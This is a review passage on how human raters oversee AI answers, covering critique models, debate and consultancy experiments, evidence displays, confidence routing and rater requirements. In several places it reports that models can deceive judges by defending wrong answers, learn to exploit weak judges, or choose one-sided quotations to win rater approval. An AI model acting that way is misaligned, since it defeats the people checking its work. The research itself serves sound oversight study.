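OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of model-written critiques with human raters. Labellers read a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, then listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The labellers needed no specialist knowledge because the passage contained the relevant facts, but they were not novices, since the researchers had trained the model on critiques from the same pool of labellers.

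Labellers with critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They may just have accepted more trivial or false complaints, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writer later judged whether labellers had found the hidden flaw and whether their other complaints were valid.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
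| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which labellers reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Labellers took about the same time in both conditions, so the critiques made them more productive. Even with critiques, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Mistaken complaints also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because labellers reported more flaws and about the same share were valid. The test could not measure false rejection, since every misleading summary had a flaw. The model-written summaries had no independent reference label, so nobody knows whether 78% is closer to the true flaw rate than 54%.

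Results were weaker when raters chose the better of two answers, the format developers commonly use to train reward models. Saunders and colleagues tested this first, measuring accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Human-written critiques improved labellers' accuracy significantly, but model-written critiques gave only small gains that could have been due to chance. This reference may have hidden some of the benefit, because it would count an error that most unaided people miss as correct.

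The experiments also give some support to the worry about omissions. Larger models wrote better critiques, but this skill showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to classify answers as good or flawed. A model may therefore give a bad answer a low score without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

### Critiques of code

Testing a critic on a model's natural errors is difficult because nobody has a complete list of them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though this rule was not strictly enforced. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the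 rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, through RLHF.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, the models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered more of the real problems than contractors working alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than unaided people.

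These contractors were much more expert than lay raters. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. Even so, they sometimes didn't know a particular software library well enough. A rater who can't read Python would be much less likely to notice that a bug was imaginary, and might behave more like the raters in the example who believe every criticism.

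The sample of natural errors was also relatively easy, because it contained only errors that a human rater had already caught. The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence about errors that people usually miss. It also measures preference between critiques, not how accurately anyone labelled the code.

In a test closer to ordinary labelling, McAleese and colleagues ran a critic model on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic found fault with an answer, a contractor reviewed it again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had already picked out the answers in the first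 group. The test also had no reference labels to show how many of the lower ratings were deserved.

Newer trials of critics with human raters are hard to find. The closest is probably the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which a model's suggestions for checking its own answer did not help. Recent work has more often replaced the human rater with a weak model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve coding and logic problems. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic reduced false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and hardly changed false rejection. In the other two pairs, it did not significantly change the judge's overall performance.

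The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A strong model will often be better at this than a lay rater, but the rater's lack of knowledge also makes them less likely to be able to check the model's claims. The study tested only five pairs of models, too few to establish a general rule, and every problem had a solution that a program could verify.

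### Debate about a text the judge can't see

A critic can make a false claim without anyone challenging it. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to expose the falsehood. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the original 2018 proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Models could not yet argue well, so the first experiments used human debaters to test whether the format helped.

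In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers questions from QuALITY, each cut to two answer options. Everyone had access to the story for 90 seconds. Some also saw quotations chosen to support each option, and others saw the same quotations with a written argument for each option. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a later survey, a quarter of the crowdworkers said they mistrusted the arguments.

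The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They allowed up to five minutes per judgment and kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% for judges who also read both rounds of argument. Judges abstained on the rest. None of these differences was significant.

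Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, but debaters could reveal short quotations, which the system marked as genuine. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, where a single consultant argued for one answer without an opponent. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of their errors in consultancy, judges had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to quote.

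Most of the judges were university debaters or members of the research team, and they learned the correct answer after every session. Lay raters without that practice might do worse. The conditions also weren't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy several months after the debates began and the participants changed over time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so an opposing debater had little deception to expose. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 also kept repeating quotations, so a second debater added less new evidence than it could have.

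In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the system generated 16 arguments and used the one a model rated most persuasive. The researchers selected the 21 judges from a group of 30, based on how well they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions. The judges had completed several weeks of training.

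Judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two options, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. In earlier research, people who had read the stories were right 89% of the time, so debate closed about 97% of the gap between them and judges without help. The 89% figure is probably too low for these questions, because the researchers kept only those on which all untimed readers had agreed. Michael and colleagues estimated a limit of 92.5% for similar questions. Using that figure, debate closed 86% of the gap and consultancy 55%. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions.

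Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were, using AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The added skill helped the debater defending the right answer more than the opponent, but it made consultants relatively better at defending wrong answers. If people respond similarly, consultancy should become more dangerous as models become more persuasive. These results depended on the verified quotations, since without them a debater could have invented a different story that the judge had no way to check.

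### Debate with lay judges

The most relevant study for lay raters is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 507 decisions by people recruited through Prolific across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, acted either as both debaters or as the consultant. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and there was no hidden text.

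Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the wider topic. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed would probably believe the false statement that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, rather than the true one that it restricted an existing market.

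| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual verdicts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements with debate were statistically significant, and the change with consultancy was not. But the debate group started ten points less accurate than the consultancy group and finished nine points more accurate, which together account for the 19-point difference between the two changes. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups of that size, a nine-point difference in final accuracy would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that debate improved people's accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than consultancy.

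The voting results reused the individual verdicts. In the combined data, people were right 61.3% of the time on average after reading a debate. If three people are each right at that rate and make independent errors, a majority vote will be right about 67% of the time, so the observed gain from voting is about what simple averaging would produce. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, and group discussion did not raise it further (62.2%).

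Even the weighted vote was wrong on more than a third of two-option questions. Carro and colleagues also tested five other models as judges. When not instructed to hold a particular belief, these models chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Copying one of their answers would have been about 20 percentage points more accurate than using the best human protocol. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human judges, because the researchers deliberately included many with false beliefs. Even so, a debate can improve lay raters' judgments and still leave them much less reliable than those of the model the raters are supposed to supervise.

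### Talking to a model that is usually right

In ordinary labelling, the model is usually right and raters know it. Recchia and colleagues reproduced these conditions in their preliminary experiment, in which 192 people each answered four specialist questions. The model got three of the four right when asked directly. Everyone made a first guess and then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted. Half of them first read two arguments, written by GPT-4, for opposite answers.

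People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time. This difference was not significant, so there is no clear evidence that the one-turn debate helped. The model was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than the first group but not the second.

The overall result may obscure a useful effect. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer, with an average shift equivalent to going from 50% to 74% confidence in it, compared with 50% to 83% for people who hadn't read the arguments. But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, because the model was right three-quarters of the time and moving strongly towards its answer was therefore a good policy.

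Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. The other 120 (63%) ended up wrong or undecided. In 20 of the 72 correct cases, the model happened to give the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. A more consistent model would give people fewer chances to find the right answer in these ways.

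*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from repeated conversations that an assistant is unreliable. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation were persuaded 67% of the time by an assistant with a good record and 21% of the time by one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust the bad assistant from its arguments alone.

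Labellers rarely find out whether their verdicts were right, so they are more like the group without feedback. The study also found only limited evidence that true claims were easier to defend than false ones, and the advantage appeared only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Nobody argued against the assistant, so the study doesn't refute the case for debate, but it suggests that most of the protection against wrong answers has to come from the opponent.

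### Why the results differ

Debate has worked best when it gave judges information they could not get otherwise. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges could not see the story, so every genuine quotation showed them part of it. In those by Parrish and colleagues, judges could already search the story and had the best quotations, so the arguments could add little. The positive results may therefore apply to a rater checking an answer about a 300-page contract, if the system can verify quotations from it. They are weaker evidence that debate helps a rater who can read all of a medical or legal answer but lacks the knowledge to assess it.

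Judges' starting beliefs also matter. Michael and colleagues used obscure science-fiction stories, about which almost nobody has an opinion, and in 91% of sessions the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. About half of Carro and colleagues' participants began with a false belief about the topic, so there were more errors for debate to correct but also more resistance to overcome. A rater who has just read a model's fluent answer probably starts out inclined to believe it.

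The choice of baseline can reverse the result. A consultant that defends the wrong answer half the time is a much worse guide than a typical model. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human consultants, judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they rejected about 12% of the right ones. In debates, judges chose the wrong side 16% of the time. If these rates stayed the same for a model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, judges would make about 15 errors with consultants and 16 with debates.

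| Protocol | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deference | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Consultancy | 4 | 11 | 85% |
| Debate | 2 | 14 | 84% |

Debate was ten points more accurate than consultancy in the experiment, but in this calculation it is slightly less accurate, and deferring to the model is more accurate than either. Judges still accept the fewest wrong answers under debate. The calculation probably understates how many they would accept under consultancy, because judges who knew that the model was usually right would defer to it more.

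For everyday labelling, a single critique may be enough. When Elasky and colleagues kept only the critic's opening statement, the AI judges did about as well as they had with the later rounds included. Human raters would then have one short text to read instead of a long exchange. A fair trial would give lay raters a mixture of right and wrong answers, with critiques of both, and measure how often they reject a right answer because of an invented error.

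It would also need to test what happens after training, since none of these experiments trained a model on human verdicts from a debate or on labels made with a critic's help. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels but introduce new ones. For example, if a critic always misses the same kind of error, training on the labels will reinforce that error.

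## Showing raters evidence without a verdict

Critiques and debates give raters more of a model's arguments to judge. A developer could instead have an assistant find the relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the rater. This spares raters from working out what to search for, which they must do when a protocol requires them to check sources themselves.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. The assistant, built at Google DeepMind, produced five kinds of information. For the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, they might look like this:

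- Search results are the assistant's queries and the pages it found, each with a short extract.
- Evidence is a list of word-for-word quotations that the assistant selected from those pages. One gives the vitamin C in 100 g of raw strawberries as 58.8 mg, and another says that adults need 40 mg a day.
- Reasoning explains what the evidence implies, in this case that 100 g of strawberries more than covers an adult's daily needs.
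- The verdict is "accurate".
- Confidence is 95%.

An evidence display shows the search results and the quotations but leaves out the rest.

### Why a verdict can help or harm

A verdict can correct raters who would have been wrong, but it can also talk them out of a correct judgment. Suppose the assistant's verdict is right on a share p of the items, and a share d of raters adopt it whatever they would have thought alone. Unaided, raters are right on a share a of the items where the verdict is right and a share b of those where it is wrong. Showing them the verdict changes their accuracy by

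d × [p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b]

The first term is the errors the verdict corrects, and the second is the correct judgments it overturns. If unaided raters are right 70% of the time, both on items where the verdict is right and on items where it is wrong, the verdict raises their accuracy only when it is right more than 70% of the time. Even then, they catch fewer of the assistant's errors than they would alone.

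Verdicts can also distort evaluations. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's suggestions shifted people's labels on subjective tasks. A developer who evaluates a model with those labels may overestimate its quality.

### Ten displays compared

Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. Prolific crowdworkers who researched the sentences online without an assistant were right 75.1% of the time. An AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (now an old model) with a search tool, was right 87.7% of the time.

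The AI rater checked each sentence 50 times. After discarding badly formatted results, the researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of results with that verdict as its confidence. On 280 sentences, its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of the crowdworkers was right on 71.3%.

The researchers then used the AI rater as an assistant and compared ten groups of crowdworkers, with each person in only one group. One group had no assistant. Each of the others saw search results alone, search results with evidence, one of six combinations that included reasoning or a verdict, or two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

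| Shown to raters | All 280 | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

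The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Only the display of search results with evidence raised overall accuracy significantly (p = .023). It raised accuracy where the AI's verdict was right and did not detectably lower it where the verdict was wrong.

Adding the reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but made them much worse when it was wrong, even though the display warned them several times that it could mislead. A verdict with a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance, even without the reasoning, but a verdict alone did not.

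By the formula above, if raters had adopted the AI's verdict equally often whether it was right or wrong, it would have had to be right on more than 68% of these sentences to help. The AI was right on only 60.5%, but accuracy still rose slightly with the full output because raters were somewhat selective. After seeing the output, they corrected about half of their errors where the AI was right and abandoned about a quarter of their correct judgments where it was wrong.

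The table combines cases where the AI approved a false sentence with cases where it rejected a true one, so its figures are not false acceptance rates.

### How much of the gap evidence closed

Evidence raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Unaided raters were 32.7 points short of full agreement with the reference labels, so evidence closed about 18% of the gap. (One figure caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, which would make it 4.0 of 30.7 points, or 13%. But the statistical results use 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown in the table.)

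The share of the gap closed is low partly because the calculation assumes the reference labels are perfect. If separate fact-checkers agreed with those labels 90% of the time on such difficult sentences, the same gain would close 26% of the gap. The evidence also came from an assistant whose own checks had reached conflicting verdicts, so its searches had probably found little conclusive evidence. About five of the six points gained came from sentences where the AI was right. The evidence therefore did little to help raters correct the AI's mistakes, which is the main reason to have people check it.

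The gain is uncertain. With nine displays to compare against the unaided group, there was a reasonable chance that one would reach p = .023 by luck (about 19% if the comparisons were independent). Showing evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays. Raters who saw evidence spent longer on each sentence than unaided raters, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

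A later round did not reproduce the gain. This time the researchers let earlier participants return, and some had also practised on other fact-checking tasks. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences and 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones. Evidence made no significant difference, while the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. Evidence also made no significant difference in a separate test that offered raters a bonus for accuracy (72.4% against 68.9%).

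Practised raters without an assistant did about as well as less practised raters with evidence (74.1% and 73.3%). This may be because the evidence display mainly spared people a search they hadn't yet learned to do well, in which case it would help new raters most. But the returning raters may have been unusually capable or keen, and they could join more than one group, so this round is a weaker comparison than the first.

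### Passages compared with explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested the same idea earlier, with GPT-3.5 as the assistant. Crowdworkers in five groups of 16 each judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, and another saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, based on the same passages.

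| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation with a verdict | 87% | 43% |

As in the Google DeepMind study, the passages helped mostly where the model was right. With so few people, the five-point difference where it was wrong could easily be due to chance. Missing evidence is one likely reason for the pattern. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked something needed to reach a verdict. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of the claims with complete evidence and 67.6% of the others, and people's accuracy also fell when evidence was missing.

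Showing people explanations for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance, but made them less accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim by inventing a fact. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. ChatGPT repeated this in the supporting explanation and correctly ranked him fifth in the opposing one, and readers had no passages to check which was right.

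People took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with passages. Explanations could also produce higher overall accuracy with a better model. If the accuracy figures in the table stayed the same, this would happen whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept 65% of the model's errors with explanations, compared with 46% with passages.

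### Newer experiments

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdict on a claim, with two evidence documents one click away. The crowdworkers decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change either figure.

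Explanations may be less harmful when the evidence is easy to reach. In earlier work that gave people links to outside pages, participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. By contrast, 64% of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim, though the share was lower among those given an explanation (55–57%) than among those without one (83%). Every group saw the AI's verdict and had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show what either contributed.

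Two studies with a shared author, Jain, tested showing raters possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed lay raters GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

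Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed raters three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model in random order and hid the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested separately, a majority or plurality of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with the suggestions. When the model's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On one set of questions about deception, they did so 11% of the time.

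One task in this study gives an actual rate of false acceptance. Raters judged whether detailed plans for an AI agent were safe. They missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans without help and 18.8% with the three suggestions. The researchers caution that differences between the groups don't prove that the suggestions caused the change. The suggestions came from a model without web search, while the model used as the benchmark on factual questions had it.

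Neither study tested evidence without an answer, though Shi and colleagues recommend testing it next. No newer experiment seems to have repeated Jain and colleagues' direct comparison of evidence with and without a verdict.

### When selected evidence misleads

An assistant that hides its verdict still influences raters, because it chooses what they see. Suppose it checks the claim that 45 minutes in boiling water makes home-canned green beans safe. It might quote official advice that boiling water is suitable for jars of fruit, and a textbook passage about boiling killing bacteria. Both quotations could be genuine, but a rater who saw only these wouldn't learn that beans are low in acid or that botulism spores can survive boiling. The rater might even feel more certain than if the assistant had given a verdict, because they would seem to have reached the conclusion themselves.

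Another model might not detect claims that are literally true but leave out important context. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges a separate verdict for such claims and found that they used it too rarely.

Jain and colleagues' first comparison is somewhat reassuring, because raters who saw quotations did no worse than unaided raters when the AI's final verdict was wrong. The quotations always came from a check that had reached that verdict, so in these cases they had been selected on the way to a wrong conclusion. Raters could also look through all the search results, including those that the assistant had not quoted.

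But the AI's checks disagreed on these sentences, so there was probably evidence on both sides. When an assistant is confidently wrong, its quotations may all support its answer. If a developer rewarded the assistant whenever raters agreed with it, it could also learn to choose more persuasive quotations, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass simple tests.

Even honestly presented evidence can mislead people who don't know how to weigh it. Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. In the Wikipedia experiment, one person judged the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times to be true, even though they found only a couple of tours mentioned.

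A developer could have a second assistant search for evidence against the answer. Researchers could test whether this works by placing genuine but one-sided quotations beside wrong answers and measuring how many more of those answers raters approve.

### Sending only uncertain items to people

Evidence takes time to read, so a developer may want raters to check only some items. Confidence-based routing keeps the AI rater's verdict when the AI rater's confidence is above a threshold and sends the other items to people. With a threshold of 62%, Jain and colleagues needed human labels for 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

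| Who labelled the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Later round: unaided raters, majority vote | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Later round: raters with evidence, majority vote | about 80% | 90.5% |

Routing beat the AI rater in every case, but the 91.3% was not due to the evidence display alone. To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers had run an extra round open to people who had already practised. If individual raters with evidence had labelled the uncertain sentences at their original accuracy of 73.3%, the overall figure would have been 89.6%. They also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflated it slightly.

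A more serious limitation is that routing misses confident errors, as does giving extra time only to low-confidence cases. The AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences it was more confident about, so even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Routing depends on the AI rater's confidence, not the tone of the original answer, so an assertive falsehood still reaches people if the AI rater is unsure about it, but not if the AI rater confidently accepts it.

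Routing has done worse on other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3% across several kinds of questions. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the items, and on deception tests, the AI's confidence identified its errors no better than chance.

Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate but often made different mistakes. Always picking the right answer when either the person or the model gave it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 set-ups, even the best routing rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the better of the two sources.

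A model can also be highly confident in labels that are mostly wrong. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) examined labels that a model gave with at least 0.9 confidence. On the median task, 81.5% of these labels were correct. On a task about empathy, the model had at least 0.9 confidence in its labels for 78% of the items, but only 38.3% of those labels were correct.

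A developer who uses routing should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' data, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 errors. That is enough to estimate roughly how many confident verdicts are wrong, as long as the raters who check the sample can recognise the errors.

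## Asking raters to explain, correct or commit first

Evidence helps only if raters think about it, and a form that takes a single click lets them answer without thinking. A developer can therefore require raters to do more than give a verdict. The table shows five such requirements, applied to the wrong answer about canned beans ("Yes, boiling kills everything dangerous, and the beans will keep for a year").

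| Demand | What the rater has to do | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Write a reason | Explain in their own words why the answer is right or wrong | A good or bad impression is no longer enough |
| Quote supporting text | Copy a sentence that supports the verdict | The rater has to read closely enough to find one |
| Supply the correct answer | Write "use a pressure canner" | The rater has to work out the answer instead of acting on a vague doubt |
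| Judge each claim separately | Give one verdict on "boiling kills everything dangerous" and another on "the beans will keep for a year" | A good impression of one part can't carry over to the rest |
| Answer first | Say whether 45 minutes of boiling is enough before seeing the model's answer | The rater has a view of their own to compare with the model's |

Developers can attach the first three demands to every verdict or only to rejections, which affects how much work each verdict takes.

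### Reasons and quotations

The main evidence on asking for reasons comes from web search rather than AI answers. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, workers gave only a verdict of relevant or irrelevant. In another, they also had to support either verdict by copying two or three sentences from the page. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version, and the reference labels came from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines that uses trained judges.

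| Labels per page | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, verdict and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 80% |
| Five, combined | 86% | 92% |

The researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated these figures, so none of the improvement came from using quotations to correct labels. One researcher judged 200 of the pages without seeing the reference labels and matched those labels 95% of the time. If we treat that as expert accuracy, asking for a quotation closed half the gap between a single rater's accuracy and an expert's.

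Requiring a quotation took experienced workers little extra time. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 seconds without one. They made up 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the labels. New workers took longer to get used to the quotation version.

*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper on the same experiment, raises another possible explanation for the gain. Both versions of the task paid five cents, so some workers may have avoided or abandoned the one that asked for quotations because it looked slower. If the careless workers left, accuracy would rise without anyone thinking harder. The researchers could check only whether experience explained the difference. In the 43% of the data they had not lost, accuracy was higher with quotations among both experienced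 workers (78.5% against 63%) and inexperienced ones (74.7% against 61.5%).

The researchers had these workers copy text from the page instead of writing their own reasons, because software can check a quotation more easily than an explanation. In a third version of the task, reviewers saw another worker's verdict and quotation, agreed or disagreed, and explained why. The first worker and one reviewer together were right 85% of the time, and the first worker and four reviewers were right 96% of the time. Every reviewer had to write a reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing one from the effect of a second look.

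The results may not all carry over to other collections of pages. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collected about 25,000 more judgments, and the 2020 paper reports that some results differed between the two studies. Discarding labels whose quotations resembled nobody else's raised accuracy from 92% to 96% in the first study but lowered it in the larger one.

Asking for quotations may do less to prevent false acceptance of AI answers than the figures for web pages suggest. Raters of web pages can quote a passage to show that a page is relevant, but they can't prove irrelevance this way, because the useful part may be elsewhere. Some workers who had to justify "not relevant" typed "N/A". With AI answers, approval is harder to justify than rejection, because one false claim is enough to reject an answer, but no single quotation can show that the whole answer is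 right. For example, a rater could justify approving the answer about beans by quoting the textbook passage on boiling, which is genuine but incomplete.

### Requiring a correction

Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make. Half the participants had to enter the right value, but only when they marked a figure as incorrect, while the other half never had to enter one.

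The researchers scored verdicts on the last seven tables, which contained four wrong figures and three correct ones, against expert labels. To test whether first impressions of the AI would last, they showed some participants only correct figures in the first three tables and others only wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to later verdicts.

Participants who had to supply corrections flagged fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones but rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others (p = 0.028), because the reduction in wrongly rejected figures outweighed the increase in missed errors.

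| | No correction required | Correction required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures approved (of 400) | 128 | 136 |
| Right figures rejected (of 300) | 110 | 88 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% |

The second group makes eight more false acceptances but 22 fewer false rejections, so it makes 14 fewer mistakes overall. Protocol A had the opposite effect, making raters more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. The second group's advantage looks larger when the model is more accurate. If the same error rates applied to a model that was right 90% of the time, raters' accuracy would rise by about six points, even though they would still catch fewer of the model's errors.

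The difference in accuracy may not be real. It amounts to one extra correct verdict for every seven people, and it disappeared in regression models that controlled for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. Those models still showed fewer flags and fewer false rejections. But entering a value takes time, so controlling for time could have removed part of the effect.

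It isn't clear why false rejections fell. Some people may have looked for the right value and realised the AI had already given it, which is the kind of thinking the demand should encourage. Others may have avoided the extra work by approving figures they doubted. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the flagged ones, so that flagging an error creates no extra work for the first group.

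Raters caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They corrected 82% of typing errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were on the screen. Only 21% of raters recognised that a figure for BlackBerry was correct, which required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Raters who lack that knowledge can't supply the right value either, so asking them for it gives them a reason to approve the answer.

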